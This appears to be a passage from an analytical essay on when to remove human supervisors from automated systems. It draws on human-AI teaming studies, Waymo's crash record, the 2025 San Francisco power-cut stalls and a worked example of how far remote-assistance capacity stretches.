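Leveson would redesign the sepsis alerts and Woods would add a nurse at night, but both assume that nurses should keep checking the program. Nobody expects a driver to approve an airbag, though, because the crash would be over before the driver could respond. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as devices that leave no time for human intervention. Engineers also take single decisions away from people when a mistake would be disastrous. A jet's reverse thrust, for instance, engages only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

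The case for taking people out of the work is that they get tired, drunk and distracted, and that watching a machine makes some of these problems worse. If the machine is also better at the task than they are, their corrections may do more harm than good.

### When the machine is better than its supervisor

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In the typical experiment, using only the stronger one would have given better results.

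The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two tasks from one group of researchers, who used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for both, illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
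| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This judgment matters in the hotel review task, where each review is either fake or genuine, so exactly one of them is right when the person and the AI disagree. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 48 reviews in every 100, and the person would be right on only about 15 of them. A person who overruled the AI on a random selection of those 48 would be wrong about twice as often as right.

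The supervisor's job gets harder as the machine improves. If a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time and its supervisor manages 90%, again with independent errors, they will disagree on 108 of every 1,000 questions, and the supervisor will be right on nine of those. Always overruling the machine would lower the pair's accuracy to 90%, while never overruling it would make the supervisor redundant. To be useful, the supervisor has to distinguish those nine cases from the other 99.

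An average of this kind weights all mistakes equally, which is a serious weakness in an argument about safety. A signaller who needlessly delays 20 trains but prevents one collision makes the railway much safer, even though the automatic system becomes less accurate.

In more than 95% of the systems tested, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to the person in advance. Those combinations beat both the AI alone and the person alone by 0.22 on average, but with so few results this could easily be chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither can do alone. It therefore provides good evidence against asking a weaker judge to approve a stronger one's decisions, but little evidence about other ways to share work.

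Trials with more capable models have mostly found the same thing. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) had 92 doctors decide how to manage patients in written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work through medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without one. Bean's study is a poor argument for removing people, though, because someone has to describe the symptoms to the model.

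One large study found the opposite. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people with AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors, which tended to cancel out. This result may depend on the people and the models having answered separately, so that no doctor saw the AI's diagnosis before making one. The Layton experiment with pilots showed that early advice can reduce this independence.

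Two reviews from 2026 do not settle the general question. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, call the evidence mixed and say that human–AI combinations can perform best when people know when to rely on the AI. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, cite a health-care review in which AI commonly improved on clinicians alone, but clinician–AI pairs rarely outperformed both the clinician and the AI working separately. As AI keeps improving, it will do better without people on more tasks. For decisions with a clear right answer, the case for removing people is probably stronger now than the published averages suggest.

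### The crash record of driverless taxis

Driving is the best test outside the laboratory, because a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to correct it. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate for human drivers:

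| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human estimate, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

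The weighting is harder to check. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction compared with human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the estimated human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco. If that estimate were double the true rate, the reduction in San Francisco would be 80%, which would change the headline figure but not the conclusion.

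The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, found in its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers read each crash description and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers, though the sample was small.

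Most of the researchers' exclusions were judgement calls, and stricter researchers might have got a different figure. But the two comparisons used different methods and agree closely on injuries. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying paper, led by Eric Teoh, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes are ones the software has limited power to prevent.

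This is strong evidence that these cars, on these streets, injure fewer people than average drivers would. It doesn't yet show whether they cause fewer deaths, because at the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only about three over the distance Waymo has covered. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The average driver is also easier to outperform than a sober, rested taxi driver in a new car with automatic braking. The evidence doesn't cover other companies, most of which publish no mileage.

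The comparison is also limited because Waymo, to match the police data, includes only crashes in which something touches its vehicle. If a stalled taxi caused two other cars to collide or delayed an ambulance, neither event would appear in the table. The same rule applies to human drivers, but large numbers of them seldom stop in the road on the same evening, as a fleet of automated taxis can.

### Doyle's catch

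In a 2016 essay, *The Risks of Autonomy*, Woods named a problem "Doyle's catch" after John Doyle, the control engineer whose work on fragile systems he had drawn on before. Modern tools make it easy to demonstrate almost anything in sufficiently ideal conditions, but most of the difficulty lies in making the system work in real ones. A demonstration therefore hides the complexity that the finished system will have to handle.

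A lap of a business park in sunshine shows very little about how a driverless car will handle rain, roadworks or a policeman waving traffic through a red light. Engineers have to add sensors, backup systems and special rules for each of these, and the additions can interact in ways that nobody saw in the demonstration. Organisations that promised a machine without people then discover that they still need them. Shneiderman quotes a law that the roboticist Robin Murphy formulated and Woods and others published in 2004. It states that every deployment of robots will fall short of its planned autonomy and leave a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem.

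"Every" is too strong, since airbags work without a control room. Waymo's 271 million miles in ordinary traffic are far more than a demonstration. The company has closed most of the gap that Doyle's catch describes when it comes to crashes, and anyone who used the catch in 2016 to predict that driverless taxis would never work was wrong.

But people are still part of Waymo's system. Its cars can send requests for help to remote staff, other employees fetch vehicles and run the depots, and the company has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. The "Laws of Responsibility" in Woods's laws of cognitive work rest on the idea that people create, operate and modify even the most autonomous machine for human purposes. The crash figures therefore describe the cars and their helpers together, and can't show how safe the cars would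 be if nobody answered their requests for help.

### Literal-minded machines and people with a stake

Woods also has a more general reason for keeping people involved, which he calls Norbert's Contrast after Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. "Artificial agents are literal minded and disconnected from the world," he wrote in 2002, whereas people are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens. He meant these as defaults, to which each party tends to return unless someone outside the system keeps working to prevent it.

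"Literal minded" described the software of 2002 well. A scheduling program designed to keep operating theatres full would have filled one that a nurse was deliberately holding for an emergency. A present-day language model that had read the nurse's messages would probably leave the theatre free, or at least ask. Woods could defend his contrast by answering that the model's developers had supplied the outside effort he mentioned. But that would make the contrast nearly impossible to refute, because any sensible behaviour by a machine could be attributed to such effort.

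*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the best scored 92%.

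Part of that drop is to be expected, because anyone who is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the error rate on everyday easy questions should be lower. Even so, a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised for thousands of steps should care more about the second figure than the first.

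The kind of mistake is more informative about Woods's contrast. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that miscounts mugs has failed to see what is in the picture, rather than taken the question too literally. That failure is closer to being "disconnected from the world". These were general-purpose models, so the result does not apply to Waymo's driving software, which has its own sensors and a much narrower task.

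The point about stakes has held up better, because a machine that sends a car into a flooded underpass has no stake in the outcome. But having a stake doesn't always make people careful. NASA's managers had a large stake in keeping the shuttle on schedule, which helped persuade them that the foam was harmless.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

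According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before crossing, which a human gives, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The outage covered such a large area that many cars sent requests at about the same time. A backlog built up, and some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, instructed its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves.

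Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. By December, its remote staff had become the first part of the system to saturate. Waymo didn't say how many cars stalled or how many remote staff were on duty. The backlog may not fully explain the stalls. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, and a car that can't reach the remote staff will wait even if some of them are free.

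Woods's contrast fits one detail well. A human driver in the city that evening would have noticed dark shop windows and a second dead traffic light, concluded that the power was out, and stopped wondering about each junction separately. The cars lacked that context, and Waymo's main remedy was to send them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions "more decisively".

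That remedy takes people further out of the work. It is reasonable, since the cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions and the waiting caused most of the reported harm. But the city still depended on people that night. Police officers directed traffic by hand, and someone at Waymo had to decide to stop the whole service, a decision no car could have made.

### A thousand cars and ten helpers

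An invented fleet shows how quickly remote help can run out. Each of its 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every ten hours. That makes 100 requests and 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy about three helpers. To be safe, the company keeps ten on duty. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, more than ten will need help at once less than 0.1% of the time.

Then the power fails, and each car would need help six times an hour. That makes 6,000 requests and 12,000 minutes of work every hour, so the company would need 200 helpers. It has ten, who together can answer 300 requests an hour.

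Within about ten minutes, nearly every car has stopped and requested help. From then on, each car repeatedly drives for eight minutes to the next dark junction, waits more than three hours for help, and gets two minutes of it. At any moment, about 40 cars are moving and 960 are standing in the road.

The company planned for three times the normal demand, and demand rose sixtyfold. Its estimate was correct for independent failures, but a power cut affects every car at once. Paying 200 people to wait for such a day would cost 20 times as much as the present staff. Reducing the demand would be cheaper. If better software let the cars cross 19 out of 20 dark junctions without help, ten helpers would be just enough on average, though queues would still form whenever requests bunched together. The company could also take 950 cars off the road straight away and let the ten helpers look after the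 other 50.

The second plan works only if each car can find somewhere safe to park without human help, and does so before the cars block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stalled taxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Helpers who deal with one car at a time, through that car's cameras, cannot easily work out that order.

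### Which work to hand over

These cases suggest four conditions to check before removing people from a task:

| Condition | Favours removing people | Favours keeping them |
|---|---|---|
| How bounded the task is | Taxi rides on mapped city streets | Reopening a city's roads after an earthquake |
| How well engineers know its failures | The machine can detect a fault and stop safely | Faults may be new, or look like normal operation |
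| Whether failures are independent | Cars get stuck one at a time, for unrelated reasons | One event or software fault affects the whole fleet |
| Time to respond | An airbag has milliseconds | A doctor has an hour and can examine the patient |

A supervisor is worth keeping only if they have enough time and also know something the machine doesn't, or at least make different mistakes. The people in the hotel-review experiment could take as long as they liked, and their involvement still made the results worse.

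The conditions can also conflict. A machine may have to act within milliseconds in a situation its designers never imagined, where it can't be relied on and a person would be too slow. The only good protection then is to limit beforehand what the machine can do. For example, 737 MAX pilots would have had much less to do if the software could have pushed the plane's nose down only once.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends changing the human role with the situation. In an electricity grid, software would balance the load unaided, because people are too slow to prevent a cascade of failures. During steady operation, a person would watch and be able to take over. Restoring service after a failure would need a person's approval, and in a crisis, people would set the software's goals and limits. The paper argues for this scheme but reports no experiment testing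 it.

The scheme puts people where they are most valuable, in new situations, but requiring them to approve each step of a recovery could recreate San Francisco's queue, since a large failure produces many such decisions at once. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis. The crisis role they describe avoids this problem better, because in a power cut one person who can order a thousand cars to park is more useful than ten who can each advise one car.

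This arrangement also needs a fallback. Waymo could suspend its service because San Francisco still had buses, ordinary taxis and residents who drove themselves. If most of the city came to rely on driverless cars, and fewer people kept up their driving skills, the same suspension would strand people. The cars might have an even better crash record by then, but the company would have much more reason to hesitate before stopping them.
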